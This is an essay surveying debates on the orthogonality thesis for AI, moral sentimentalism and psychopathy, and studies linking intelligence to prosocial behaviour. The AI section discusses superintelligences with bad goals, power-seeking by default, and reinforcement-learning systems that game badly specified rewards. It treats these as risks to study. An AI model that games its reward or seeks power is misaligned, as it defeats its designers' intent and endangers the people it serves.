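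People do revise their final goals, as Dung recognises. He suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we do not revise. This concedes too much, because the pension swindler and a nurse would then have the same final goals, and the morally important difference between them would lie elsewhere. He also suggests, more promisingly, that the goals of many AI systems may come from a process independent of their reasoning, even if ours do not.

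The football argument also assumes that an agent can be moved only by goals it already has, which is Hume's disputed claim. And it concerns an agent that already has a bad goal. Railton suggests that a system that learned enough to become superintelligent would probably pick up moral concern along the way, and a desire to keep its goals would then protect that concern too. Dung notes that Railton's conclusion is strictly compatible with the thesis. But if true, the conclusion would still undermine the argument that superintelligence is dangerous.

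The other objection, from Olle Häggström, is based on moral realism and internalism. On this view, a superintelligence would know the moral truths, and this knowledge would motivate it. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. Many internalists, including Smith, hold only a weaker version, but Dung grants the strong one for the sake of argument.

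Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what we may call a moral judgement, and that it does not predict what an intelligent machine will do. Internalists accept that a professor of moral philosophy could give excellent ethical advice without caring about any of it. They say that she, like the pension swindler, is not really making moral judgements. If a superintelligence announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalism would imply only that the announcement was not a sincere moral judgement, which Dung calls "not comforting".

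A realist could answer that a machine which makes no moral judgements does not know the moral truths, and is therefore less intelligent than it seemed. Dung thinks this lack has nothing to do with intelligence. He is right on Bostrom's definition, since the machine may still predict and plan just as well. The realist can define intelligence more broadly, but people who worry about superb planners with bad goals will still worry about them, even if those planners no longer count as highly intelligent.

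Dung's positive case is more tentative. It draws on *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries things out and training adjusts it to earn more of a numerical reward. Designers can train systems to be very good at earning almost any kind of reward, provided it does not come too rarely. Even a large and sophisticated model can learn to pursue only the score in a video game. When designers specify the reward badly, such systems often find a way to earn points without playing the game as intended, such as going in circles forever. If we treat the reward as the system's final goal, skill and goal seem to vary independently.

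Dung leaves open whether this holds for the wide range of real-world tasks a superintelligence could perform. A system might learn to play a game from almost any scoring rule but need a much narrower set of rewards to learn to run a company or negotiate a treaty. He adds that the argument may not extend to other ways of training AI, where it is harder to tell what a system's final goal would be, if it had one.

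### Does education improve people's goals?

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepts that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as some people with IQs of 180 care mostly about heroin. But he rejects the "practically-relevant version" of the thesis that intelligence and goals are independent. He proposes instead a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", which says that the two can be independent but usually aren't unless something separates them. If they were independent, he argues, we couldn't expect education to improve people morally. It would help people who shared our values and make everyone else more dangerous. Yet he thinks education has widened our sympathies and helped to end slavery and emancipate women.

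Hume's account can explain this without supposing that knowledge creates concern. Most people already have some benevolence. Someone who supports slavery because he believes that slaves are content may turn against it when he learns how they live, just as the man stops wanting the fruit when he learns how it tastes. A person with no benevolence would not change his mind on learning the same facts, though he might use them to run a plantation. Besides teaching facts, schools also praise kindness and punish bullying. So the history of education is good evidence that knowledge makes people morally better, but much weaker evidence that it would do the same for a machine, which may have no sympathy to start with.

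Aaronson also cites the Second World War, saying that the scientists and philosophers who supported Hitler were mostly second-rate, with Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan among the few exceptions, while the Allies attracted the best minds. But many of the scientists he lists were Jewish, and Albert Einstein, for example, did not need unusual intelligence to see what was wrong with a movement that persecuted Jews. Armstrong argues the opposite and lists scientists who did evil or supported it, including Philipp Lenard, a Nobel laureate who backed Hitler. Neither his list nor Aaronson's is a random sample of intelligent people.

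Bentham's Bulldog, whose case against the thesis rests on moral realism, quotes Aaronson with approval. He points out that we can imagine a being that reasons brilliantly about everything except evolution, which it denies, but we would not expect a superintelligence to be like that, because the ability to reason about other things should carry over. He thinks the paperclip maximiser is a similar case, and that being able to imagine one is little evidence about what we would actually build. He also notes that evolution selected our ancestors for breeding, yet they acquired a general ability to reason, which let their descendants criticise their own instincts. This shows that intelligent creatures can drift away from the goals for which a process selected them, but not which way they will drift.

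A commenter called yefreitor accused the essay of circular reasoning. Yefreitor argued that the only thing wrong with Parfit's man is that he wants something ridiculous, and that anyone who assumes a sufficiently intelligent agent could not want something ridiculous is already assuming that the orthogonality thesis is false.

### Possible agents and likely ones

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for defending the modest claim that intelligent agents with bad goals are possible, and then talking as if they had shown something much bolder. The bolder claim may be that such agents are fairly likely, or that intelligence and goals have no statistical relationship, so that a superintelligence would almost certainly have goals incompatible with human survival. In the author's informal poll of readers, 14 of 16 said the orthogonality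 thesis implied little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. In a second poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is possible. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that the wording confuses people.

The essay gives several reasons why intelligence and good goals might go together in practice. Nearly all developers want machines that do not kill everyone, so most machines may have decent goals even if others are possible. A machine without some real sense of social responsibility might also be much worse at predicting how people will behave. The essay also notes that Bostrom does not treat all goals as equally likely, since he says a machine with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to build than one with human values.

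Armstrong concedes much of this. He describes the thesis as mainly a warning to designers that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals. In the draft, he expects the thesis to have "pretty much collapsed" just before the first human-level AI is built, because people will by then know roughly which goals their methods produce.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the thesis modestly, as the claim that training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will care about human welfare or be averse to power. If most possible goals also give an agent some reason to seek power, then before releasing a system we should not be extremely confident that it won't do so. This warning can matter even though it doesn't tell us how likely the danger is. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), also use the thesis to challenge the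 unspoken assumption that a system becomes more moral as its performance improves.

Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that the thesis does not apply to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn by predicting human text. Most authors write what their readers will find acceptable, so a model learns their values along with their facts. Given the words "Killing innocent people is", it will almost certainly produce something like "morally wrong", because people usually continue the sentence that way. Unlike the two planners with their lorries, such a model has no separate part that holds its goal.

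Heylighen thinks that separating goals from knowledge would severely impair an intelligent agent. A machine that judged options only by how many paperclips they produced would have to consider an endless list of obstacles, including termites, sunspots and nesting birds, and then every way of dealing with each one. This is a version of the *frame problem*, the difficulty of identifying what is relevant without examining everything. Humans avoid it because their many values direct their attention, and he thinks language models have learned to do the same from human writing.

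He is probably right that no agent can examine everything, and that a model which learns from human writing starts much closer to human values than a random point on Bostrom's graph. But human writing also includes propaganda, confidence tricks and the speeches of villains, and a model that predicts text well must be able to continue those too. The need to ignore what is irrelevant also does not favour good values over bad ones. A chess program ignores most possible lines of play, guided only by its estimate of which moves lead to a win. When the pension swindler writes to a widow, she doesn't consider thousands of useless sentences, because she knows what she wants from the letter.

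## The view that morality rests on feeling, and the argument from psychopathy

Hume also argued that moral judgements cannot come from reason alone, because they move people to act and reason by itself does not. Later in the *Treatise* he asks the reader to examine a wilful murder from every side. He says you will find motives, intentions and actions, but you will not find the vice until you notice the disapproval in yourself.

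If a man lets his neighbour drown because he doesn't want to get his shoes wet, we are angry with him and think he acted wrongly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism*, sentimentalists believe that these two responses are closely related, "with the feeling in the driving seat". A rationalist can accept that we have both responses but hold that we are angry because we have recognised that he did wrong.

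The American philosopher Jesse Prinz defends one of the strongest forms of sentimentalism. In *Against Empathy*, he equates moral judgements with feelings of praise or blame. On this view, someone who calls torture wrong but has no tendency to feel anything against torturers has not really judged it wrong. In *Is Morality Innate?*, he adds that moral rules differ from other rules in the emotions behind them. But he denies that empathy has to be one of those emotions. A person can disapprove of tax evasion without picturing anybody it hurts, and Prinz thinks that empathy is mostly bad for morality. So evidence that psychopaths lack empathy would not by itself do much to support his view. He has to show that they lack emotions such as guilt, and that this lack explains their moral failings.

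### Nichols and the dinner guest

In Shaun Nichols's milder theory, a moral judgement normally draws on both a set of rules, which children learn mainly from other people, and an emotional response to the kind of act the rules forbid. Neither is enough alone, so we don't morally condemn an earthquake, even though it upsets us, or a breach of a school dress code that upsets nobody.

Nichols wanted to explain the *moral/conventional distinction*. By about the age of four, most children think that hitting another child would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that wearing pyjamas to school would be fine if the teacher allowed it. Nichols proposed that we judge the two cases differently because the thought of a child in pain upsets us and the thought of pyjamas does not.

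If he is right, people should also object to a harmless act that disgusts them, even when an authority allows it. In *Norms with feeling* (2002), Nichols tested this with a story about Bill, a dinner guest who spits in his water glass before drinking from it. He asked whether this would be all right if the hosts had told everyone beforehand that they could spit in their food or drink. People's answers were closer to those they gave about hitting than to those about pyjamas. In a second experiment, people who scored low on a disgust questionnaire were more willing to accept the spitting if the hosts allowed it.

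Edward Royzman and colleagues repeated the first experiment but also asked whether Bill had affected anyone badly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, 71 per cent thought he had, because the other guests would be upset, and these people were more likely to condemn him whether or not the hosts allowed what he did. When the researchers gave out the disgust questionnaire two weeks in advance, the scores no longer predicted whether people would condemn such acts in a society that accepted them. So a belief about harm may explain the judgments that Nichols attributed to disgust.

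Prinz also thinks that emotion is sufficient for a moral judgement, which suggests that even an irrelevant feeling should change people's verdicts. Psychologists have tried to produce such feelings with dirty desks, foul smells and bitter drinks. In one study, volunteers who had learned under hypnosis to feel disgust at a particular word rated an act of bribery 91 out of 100 for wrongness on average, compared with 79 in the control group, so both groups thought it was wrong. *The Limits of Emotion in Moral Judgment* (May, 2018) cites a review of 51 such experiments, with over 5,000 participants, which found a very small effect overall and none in the unpublished studies. This is a bigger problem for Prinz than for Nichols, who never claimed that a feeling could produce a moral judgement without a rule.

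Even if feelings cannot create moral judgements, people may still need feelings to make them. Testing this requires someone who lacks those feelings but is otherwise normal, and Prinz calls psychopathy "the perfect test case".

### The argument in steps

Nichols put the argument forward in *How Psychopaths Threaten Moral Rationalism* (2002), and Prinz gave a version of it in 2006. It goes roughly like this:

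1. Psychopaths reason about as well as other people.
2. They lack certain emotions, such as guilt and distress at other people's suffering.
3. Their moral judgement or their moral motivation is defective.
4. The best explanation of the moral defect is the missing emotions, since their reasoning is sound.
5. So moral judgement or moral motivation depends on emotion.

Step 4 is an inference to the best explanation. Nichols supports it by pointing out, as Wonderly reports, that very young children and many people with severe cognitive disabilities can tell moral rules from conventional ones. The task therefore cannot need much reasoning, so it would be strange if a cunning adult failed it because he could not reason well enough.

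The "or" in steps 3 and 5 hides a difficulty. Nichols also uses psychopaths to attack internalism, which requires people who judge that killing is wrong but do not care. He says that most of us think psychopaths make such judgements. But Reichlin, in *The Neosentimentalist Argument Against Moral Rationalism*, objects that by Nichols's own standard, people who cannot tell moral rules from conventional ones lack the capacity for moral judgement. Nichols could reply that psychopaths have a partial grasp of wrongness. An internalist would then say that the missing part is what motivates the rest of us.

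Zarpentine uses the argument from psychopathy against Smith's claim that fully rational people's desires would converge. The philosopher Philippa Foot had asked why an amoral man could not think that the "should" of morality gives him no reason to act, as most of us think of the "should" of etiquette. Zarpentine thinks that psychopaths see morality this way because they lack feeling, and that some of them may still be fully rational.

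### How a child might learn that hurting is wrong

In 1995 the British psychologist James Blair proposed a mechanism by which a lack of feeling could damage moral judgement. In some species, an animal winning a fight stops when the loser signals submission, as a dog does by baring its throat. Blair suggested that people have a similar reflex, so that a sad face or the sound of crying makes a normal child stop and feel uncomfortable.

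Suppose a small girl pulls another child's hair. The other child cries, and the crying makes her uncomfortable. After this happens several times, the thought of pulling hair alone makes her uncomfortable, much as Pavlov's dogs came to salivate at a sound that usually came before food. The same happens with biting and kicking, until the thought of hurting people in any way is unpleasant. Nobody cries when she wears pyjamas to school, so she learns not to wear them there only because adults tell her off. If the teacher then allows both hitting and pyjamas, only hitting still feels bad to her.

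A child who barely reacted to crying would have to learn both rules from being told off. He might know all the rules and see no difference in kind between them. Blair reported finding this pattern in psychopathic prisoners, but a larger study later found no link between it and overall psychopathy scores.

Nichols thinks the mechanism explains too little, so he adds a set of rules to the account. A child who sees a baby cry after a vaccination may be just as uncomfortable, but she does not usually conclude that the nurse did something wrong.

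Prinz also objects that people with high psychopathy scores often commit many kinds of crime, and weak inhibition of violence would not explain crimes such as forging cheques. He adds that children seem to draw the moral/conventional distinction before they are three, long before they appeal to empathy to explain why an act is wrong. Prinz concludes that psychopaths have a more general emotional deficit. He argues that because they feel little fear or sadness, they never acquire guilt or distress on other people's behalf, and so cannot make moral judgements.

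Heidi Maibom, a philosopher who defends rationalism, replies to this kind of account that learning from reward and punishment is a rational ability, so a child who cannot learn morality this way has a defect of reason. But rats learn to avoid electric shocks in much the same way. If such learning counts as reason, then Hume and Kant hardly disagreed about reason's role in morality.

### Bad reasoners

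Maibom's main argument is against premise 1. In *Moral Unreason* (2005), she argues that psychopaths are bad at practical reasoning, or reasoning about what to do. They focus narrowly on their goal, overrate their own abilities and are slow to change course when things go badly.

The last problem shows up in a card game that the psychologist Joseph Newman and his colleagues gave to prisoners in the 1980s. At first almost every card won money, but the chance of winning fell steadily, so it made sense to stop at some point. The psychopathic prisoners kept playing for longer than the others and lost more. When everyone had to wait a few seconds after each card and look at the results so far, the difference disappeared. These men could apparently work out that they were losing, but did so only when something made them pause.

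Maibom thinks such problems also interfere with morality as Kant understood it. To see what is wrong with a false promise, the man who needs a loan has to keep his aim in mind while imagining what lenders would do if everyone made false promises. If he can think only about the money, he won't imagine how lenders would respond. He will also be bad at choosing means to his ends and at noticing when a foreseeable result of one plan ruins another.

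Jeanette Kennett makes a similar case. In her view, the psychopath is rational only over short periods, at best. He may decide in the morning to become a professional athlete and in the afternoon to become a doctor, without training for either. She also thinks a rational agent must be able to ask whether a desire gives him a good reason to act, and to restrain himself if it does not. Children begin to develop these abilities at about the age when they begin to tell moral rules from conventional ones, which Kennett takes as a sign that the two are connected. In *Do psychopaths really threaten moral rationalism?* (2006), she concludes that the evidence from psychopathy is entirely compatible with rationalism.

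There is good evidence that many psychopathic offenders plan badly, which makes premise 1 doubtful as it stands. It is less clear that bad planning explains their lack of morality. Four-year-olds are also impulsive, easily distracted and unrealistic in their ambitions, yet they know that hitting is different from wearing pyjamas. Many adults with attention problems miss deadlines and lose their keys without being callous.

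If a drug cured the attention problems of the man who robbed the petrol station for beer money, he would probably go home for his wallet next time, but perhaps only because he could now picture the prison sentence clearly. Maibom's list of defects doesn't explain why he would start to care about the attendant's injuries.

Rationalists again face the old problem of defining rationality without building morality into it. *On Rational Amoralists* argues that amoral people are not always bad at getting what they want, and that calling them irrational in any more demanding sense raises conceptual problems. Kennett sets a more demanding standard of this kind by requiring an agent to reflect on whether his desires give him good reasons. But the pension swindler could reflect carefully on her desire for the widows' money and decide that it gave her a good reason to take it.

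Another way to defend rationalism is to give emotion a role in reasoning. Coates (2017), in *Moral Rationalism and Psychopathy*, accepts that the psychopath's problem is mainly emotional, but argues that we need feelings to respond to reasons at all. He draws on the neurologist Antonio Damasio, whose patients with damage to the front of the brain could score well on intelligence tests and still make disastrous decisions about money and work. Damasio thought they had lost the gut feelings that steer the rest of us away from bad options. If prudence needs feeling too, it is hard to accept both premise 1 and premise 2, because people who lack the relevant emotions will not reason normally about what to do. A sentimentalist might welcome this, since it gives feeling an even larger role than the argument from psychopathy did. Rationalists and sentimentalists would still disagree about whether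 feelings help us notice reasons that already exist.

### The comparison with autism

Kennett's *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002) challenges the popular idea that psychopaths are amoral because they lack empathy. Psychologists had also described autism as a lack of empathy, but autistic people do not generally share the psychopath's indifference to morality. Many are unusually conscientious, and work out explicitly what other people pick up without thinking. Temple Grandin, an autistic professor of animal science, has described sorting rules into "really bad things", "courtesy rules", "illegal but not bad" and "sins of the system", which is a deliberately constructed version of the moral/conventional distinction.

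Kennett concludes that morality depends on a concern to act on good reasons, which she calls reverence for reason, and that empathy, or feeling what other people feel, is less important. On this account, autistic people may have the concern without the empathy, and psychopaths have neither. She takes this to support Kant's view of morality over Hume's.

Other philosophers have drawn a much harsher conclusion from the same description of autism. Critical Neurodiversity's *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (2020), by an autistic writer, describes an argument that it traces to Deborah Barnbaum's book *The Ethics of Autism*. The argument is that autistic people have an empathy deficit and moral agency requires empathy, so autistic people are not full moral agents. Kennett rejects the claim that moral agency requires empathy, but she largely assumes the empathy deficit.

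Later research has made that deficit doubtful. Autistic people often have trouble with cognitive empathy, but many are distressed when they learn that someone is suffering. In a 2010 brain-imaging study, Geoffrey Bird and colleagues found that weak responses to another person's pain were associated with *alexithymia*, a difficulty in identifying one's own feelings, and not with autism itself. Alexithymia is common among autistic people, but many do not have it. The autistic sociologist Damian Milton has also argued that the misunderstanding is mutual, since non-autistic people are often bad at reading autistic people, although this is not diagnosed as a disorder.

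If autistic people have affective empathy, they are not an example of morality without it, and Kennett's argument against Hume is much weaker. The comparison then starts to support the view that morality rests on feeling. Blair's mechanism requires a child to react to crying but not to understand what the crying child is thinking. Blair tested autistic children in 1996 and found that they could draw the moral/conventional distinction, as his theory predicted. Nichols uses the same result to argue that concern for others' suffering needs very little insight into their minds, which would explain why both three-year-olds and autistic children can judge that hurting people is wrong.

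Kennett can still point out that a feeling of distress does not tell you what to do about it. An autistic man who learns that a joke has hurt his colleague may need a lot of reasoning to work out why, and he deserves credit for making the effort. Kennett says he is motivated by reverence for reason. Hume would say he is motivated by one of the calm passions that we mistake for reason, and the philosopher Victoria McGeer, in a reply to Kennett, also traces the moral concerns of autistic people to feeling. The autism research cannot settle this disagreement, because both sides expect the man to apologise.

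### Findings that would hurt each side

Evidence from brain injuries is a bigger problem for Prinz's view than for Nichols's. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, is important for emotion. Adina Roskies has argued that people who injure it as adults can keep their moral beliefs but lose the inclination to act on them. But according to Reichlin, people with damage there from early in life seem never to acquire normal moral judgement. Similarly, an adult who goes deaf can go on talking, though a child who is born deaf will not learn to speak simply by listening to other people.

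May thinks emotion and moral judgement are connected in roughly this way. Small children cannot attend to everything or follow complicated arguments, so they need emotions to direct their attention to what matters. Once they have learned to make moral judgements, they can do so without the emotions. Nichols can accept this, since he doubts that an adult needs to feel anything at the moment of judging. It is harder for Prinz to accept, because he thinks the judgement consists of feeling. He would have to say that Roskies's patients, like the psychopath, only repeat the words.

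Maibom's and Kennett's arguments would be in serious doubt if callous people turned out to be good practical reasoners. Most studies use prisoners, who may plan worse than psychopaths who haven't been caught. In *Psychopathy*, Jurjako, Malatesti and McMillan mention research suggesting that these "successful" psychopaths have better than average self-control and reasoning. The study they cite, from 2001, included only 13 such men. It also found that their heart rates rose more under stress than other people's, so they may not have had the same emotional deficit as the prisoners. A convincing case against Maibom and Kennett would need a larger group of patient, well-organised people who felt no guilt or concern for anyone.

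Sentimentalists should worry about the opposite case, someone who feels no guilt and no distress at others' suffering but still treats them scrupulously. Kennett thought the autistic people she described fit this case, but they probably do not. If researchers did find such people, Nichols and Prinz could still look for some other emotion behind the good conduct. Unless they said in advance which emotions count, no finding could refute their view.

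All these philosophers rely on premise 3, since sentimentalists and rationalists have mostly competed to explain why psychopaths are morally defective. If psychopaths turn out to make normal moral judgements, rationalists have no bad judgements to explain by a defect of reason, and sentimentalists lose their best evidence that judgement depends on emotion. Maibom has since become more cautious. In a 2018 article that Jurjako and colleagues summarise, she describes the research on psychopaths' empathy as mixed and asks whether psychopathy is a single condition.

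The claim about motivation in premise 3 is easier to defend, because few people doubt that many psychopathic offenders care very little about their victims. If the argument uses only this claim, it shows at most that moral motivation depends on feeling. That would not have troubled Kant much, because he treated a kind of moral feeling as a precondition for responding to reason.

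## Do more intelligent people behave better?

If moral motivation depends on feeling, there is no obvious reason why clever people should treat others better than the rest of us do, but there is a reason if Singer is right that reasoning makes it harder to put our own interests first. Neither view leads to a precise prediction, but we can at least check whether people who do well on intelligence tests also do more for others.

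For decades, the Swedish army tested the intelligence of almost every young man in the country, which makes Sweden a good place to study this question. In *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior*, Elinder and Erixson (2025) linked the scores of 1.2 million Swedes to official records of whether they gave to charity, voted or had an environmentally friendly car. Earlier researchers often relied on questionnaires, in which people tend to exaggerate their good deeds.

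The men took the test at 18 or 19, between 1969 and 1997. It covered logic, verbal ability, spatial ability and technical understanding. High scorers got more attractive postings, so the men had a reason to try. The army put the results on a scale from 1 (an IQ below 76) to 9 (above 126).

Elinder and Erixson then looked at what these men did in middle age. From 2012 to 2015, Swedish charities reported gifts of 200 kronor (about $20) or more to the tax agency, so that donors could get a tax reduction. Electoral rolls showed who had voted in the 2009 election to the European Parliament. The vehicle register showed whose household had a car that ran on ethanol, natural gas, biodiesel or electricity.

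Men with the top ability score were more than five times as likely as men with the lowest to have given to charity, more than three times as likely to have voted, and almost twice as likely to have an eco-friendly car. All three became more common with every step up the scale. The table shows the increases associated with one extra standard deviation of ability, about 15 IQ points, in Elinder and Erixson's 2023 working paper, with percentage points in brackets.

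| | All men | Within pairs of twin brothers | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave to charity | 41% (7.1) | 26% (4.7) | 22% (6.8) |
| Voted | 30% (12.8) | 11% (4.8) | 16% (8.9) |
| Had an eco-friendly car | 14% (1.7) | 13% | 6% (0.9, not significant) |

The first column barely changed when the study came out in *The Economic Journal*. Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* gives the published figures as 40, 31 and 14 per cent.

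These are relative increases, so they look bigger than they are. Only about 17 per cent of the men had made a recorded gift. Among men one standard deviation above average in intelligence, the share was roughly 24 per cent, so about three-quarters of them gave nothing that the tax agency recorded. They may have been generous in other ways, since the register doesn't include coins put in a collecting tin or volunteer work such as coaching children's football.

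In percentage points, the link with giving is almost the same for women as for men. It looks only half as strong for women because more of them gave in the first place. The women in the study may not be typical of Swedish women, since there were only about 3,200 of them and all had volunteered for a test that was compulsory for men.

### What twins can rule out

Clever children tend to have clever parents, who may also teach them to give and to vote. These children are also more likely to grow up in comfortable neighbourhoods, with less exposure to lead and dirty air. Any of these things could produce both a high intelligence score and a habit of giving, even if intelligence had no effect on giving.

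Elinder and Erixson therefore compared 5,890 pairs of twin brothers to see whether the twin with the higher score was also more likely to give, vote or have an eco-friendly car. Twins have the same parents and usually the same school and street, so these cannot explain a difference between them. They also accounted for a psychologist's assessment of each man at enlistment, which covered traits such as persistence and willingness to take responsibility.

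Within pairs, the higher-scoring brother was still more likely to give and to vote, but both links were weaker than among the twins as a whole. For giving, the increase fell by more than a third, from 7.6 points to 4.7. For voting, it fell by more than 60 per cent, which suggests that men pick up much of their voting habit from their families and surroundings.

The link with cars stayed about the same size, but the estimate was imprecise and only just statistically significant. Petrova (2026), in *Intelligence found to predict prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving*, reports that the link is no longer significant in the published version, which uses 5,786 pairs. Petrova also reports that shared background explains about half of the original association, much as in the working paper.

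Other differences between brothers remain. Elinder and Erixson identified twins by their parents and date of birth, which does not separate identical twins from fraternal ones, and fraternal twins share only about half of the genes that vary between people. Twins also have different experiences. If a boy gets meningitis at six and misses a year of school, he may score lower than his twin at 18 and, at 50, have fewer friends who ask him to sponsor a charity run. The illness would then have lowered both his score and his giving, without the lower score causing him to give less.

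The army's psychologists did not measure empathy either, which might vary between brothers along with ability. Elinder and Erixson say they know of no workable way to estimate the effect of intelligence on anything without bias. The twin results make it harder to believe that family background explains the whole link, but they do not come from an experiment.

### Caring more, or getting round to it

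Even if ability makes people more likely to do these things, it may not make them care more about others. People can vote to get their own taxes cut, or choose an ethanol car because the fuel is cheap. Elinder and Erixson claim only that the three behaviours have a prosocial element, not that it is the main one.

Giving is the most convincing of the three. Only people who gave at least 2,000 kronor in a year could get the tax reduction. If men had given mainly for that reason, many would have given exactly 2,000, but there was no clear cluster at that amount. The common amounts were 200, 1,000 and 2,400 kronor, the last probably from people who gave 200 a month.

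A related study of vaccination suggests another way ability might help. Elinder (2019), in *Altruism, bequests and charitable giving*, reports that Swedes with higher ability were more likely to get vaccinated against Covid-19 and did so sooner. Here too, the higher-scoring twin was ahead. But the gap almost disappeared when people were given an appointment in advance instead of having to book one.

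Many of the less able people who had stayed away were probably willing to go but had not got round to booking. If they had stayed away because they cared less about infecting others, a letter with a date on it should not have made so much difference, because they could still have stayed at home. An appointment may also have been enough to bring in people who had no strong feelings either way. In both cases, the gap had little to do with how much people cared about their neighbours.

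Something similar could be true of voting, since a well-meaning man who forgets the date of the election looks the same on the electoral roll as one who doesn't care. This explanation is less likely for the giving, because a donor only had to tell the charity his identity number, and the charity handled everything else.

Some direct evidence links intelligence to concern for others, but all of it relies on self-reports. Elinder and Erixson had survey answers from 581 of the men, and those who scored one standard deviation higher in ability rated themselves 0.15 standard deviations more altruistic on average. Under their agreement with the respondents, they could not check whether the men who called themselves altruistic had given more. In *Why are smarter individuals more prosocial?*, Guo, Sun and colleagues (2019) gave 518 Chinese students a reasoning test and several questionnaires. The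 students who reasoned better reported more helpful behaviour. They also reported taking other people's perspectives more, feeling more concern for them and caring more about being a moral person, which could explain the link. Clever students may also be better at spotting which answers make them look good.

Education's role is unclear. In the working paper, adjusting for income, schooling and family situation barely changed the twin results. Petrova says that in the published version education explains part of the link and income does not. Yet Elinder found that a Swedish school reform of the 1950s and 1960s, which lengthened schooling and increased teaching about citizenship, did not make pupils more generous, more tolerant or more likely to vote later in life. This is some evidence against Aaronson's suggestion that education improves people morally, although the effects of a primary school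 reform may not apply to universities.

The answer also depends on which behaviour we count as good. Mollerstrom and Seim (2014), in *Cognitive Ability and the Demand for Redistribution*, used the same army tests and found that Swedes with higher scores wanted less redistribution of income. A socialist might call them selfish for giving a little to charity but voting to keep the rest of their money, while a conservative might see nothing selfish in their answers.

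### Games for money

Economists have tried to measure generosity more directly by giving people money and watching what they do with it. In the *dictator game*, one player receives a sum and decides how much, if any, to give to a stranger. A selfish player of any intelligence can see that giving nothing pays best.

Results from such games are mixed. Elinder and Erixson's review lists four studies in which more intelligent people were less generous or cooperative, two that found no link and three in which they were more so. One of those three is the questionnaire study by Guo and colleagues, so only two of the positive results come from games. Many of the experiments use university students, who differ less in ability than a whole generation of Swedish men, which would make a real link harder to detect. Still, the games give little support to the idea that more intelligent people are kinder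 when kindness costs them money and brings them nothing in return.

The pattern is clearer when people play each other repeatedly. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Suppose they get £3 each if both cooperate and £1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets £5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, defecting always pays more, because a player gets £5 instead of £3 if the other cooperates and £1 instead of nothing if the other defects. Satoshi Kanazawa and Linus Fontaine found that more intelligent people defected more often in a one-off game of this kind, which is one of the four negative results.

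Now suppose that after every round there is a three-in-four chance of another, so that a game lasts four rounds on average. Your partner cooperates until you defect, and then defects for the rest of the game. If you always cooperate, you can expect 4 × £3 = £12. If you defect from the start, you get £5 in the first round and £1 in each later round. There are three later rounds on average, so you can expect £8. VoxEU's *Why societies cooperate* explains that the threat of retaliation can make cooperation the best choice for each player, even though defecting pays more in the current round.

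In *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos had people play this game in groups with either higher or lower scores on a reasoning test. Both kinds of group cooperated about equally often at first, but cooperation then rose until it was almost complete in the higher-scoring groups and declined in the others. The published version, *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), adds that the effect was strong when players had to weigh a quick gain against a later loss.

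The more intelligent players differed in how they responded to experience. If they had simply been nicer, we might have expected them to cooperate more from the start. A selfish player who worked out the sums above would have responded the same way. The experiment therefore shows that intelligent people can learn to cooperate without extra goodwill. It does not show that these players were selfish, because a kind player might also have responded this way after finding that the others could be trusted.

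A later experiment makes the selfish explanation more plausible. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players how intelligent their partners were. This reduced cooperation, because the more intelligent players were less trusting of partners of lower ability. Players also took part in a game called the battle of the sexes, in which both players want to do the same thing but disagree about which, like a couple choosing between the opera and a football match. When the two outcomes were not very unequal, the more intelligent players tried to force the one they preferred.

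Thinking harder may even make people less generous. *Cooperation, Fast and Slow*, a meta-analysis by the psychologist David Rand, combined 67 studies that pushed people towards either intuition or deliberation. People who relied on intuition cooperated 17.3 per cent more when cooperating could not benefit them, but there was no significant difference when it could. Other researchers have since disputed the effect, and deliberating is not the same as being intelligent. But if Rand is right, many people's first impulse is to cooperate, and some of them decide against it after thinking.

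### The brilliant psychopath

Fictional psychopaths, such as Hannibal Lecter in *The Silence of the Lambs*, are often cleverer than everyone around them. The idea also has some appeal outside fiction, because deceiving people for years seems mentally demanding.

In *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad–Intelligence Connection*, O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2013) tested the "evil genius" hypothesis, that people with *dark triad* traits tend to be more intelligent. These traits are psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a cold readiness to manipulate people). Across 48 samples, the researchers found no consistent link between intelligence and any of the three. They also rejected the opposite idea, that people of low intelligence turn to manipulation to make up for it.

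However, they left out prisoners, for whom Hare had designed his checklist, and psychiatric patients. Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues (2019) included both groups in *Untangling Intelligence, Psychopathy, Antisocial Personality Disorder, and Conduct Problems* and found an average correlation of -.07 between intelligence and total psychopathy scores. People with higher psychopathy scores tend to do very slightly worse on intelligence tests.

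Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one thing that goes with variation in the other. Here that is 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.0049, or about half of one per cent. A standard deviation of IQ is 15 points, so someone one standard deviation above average in psychopathy should have an IQ about 1 point below average (0.07 × 15), a difference too small to notice in conversation.

If intelligence and psychopathy were unrelated, 100 of every 10,000 people with an IQ of 130 would have psychopathy scores in the top one per cent of the population. With a correlation of -.07, and assuming that both traits follow a bell curve, about 67 would. Brilliant psychopaths should therefore exist, but they are a little rarer than they would be by chance and far from typical.

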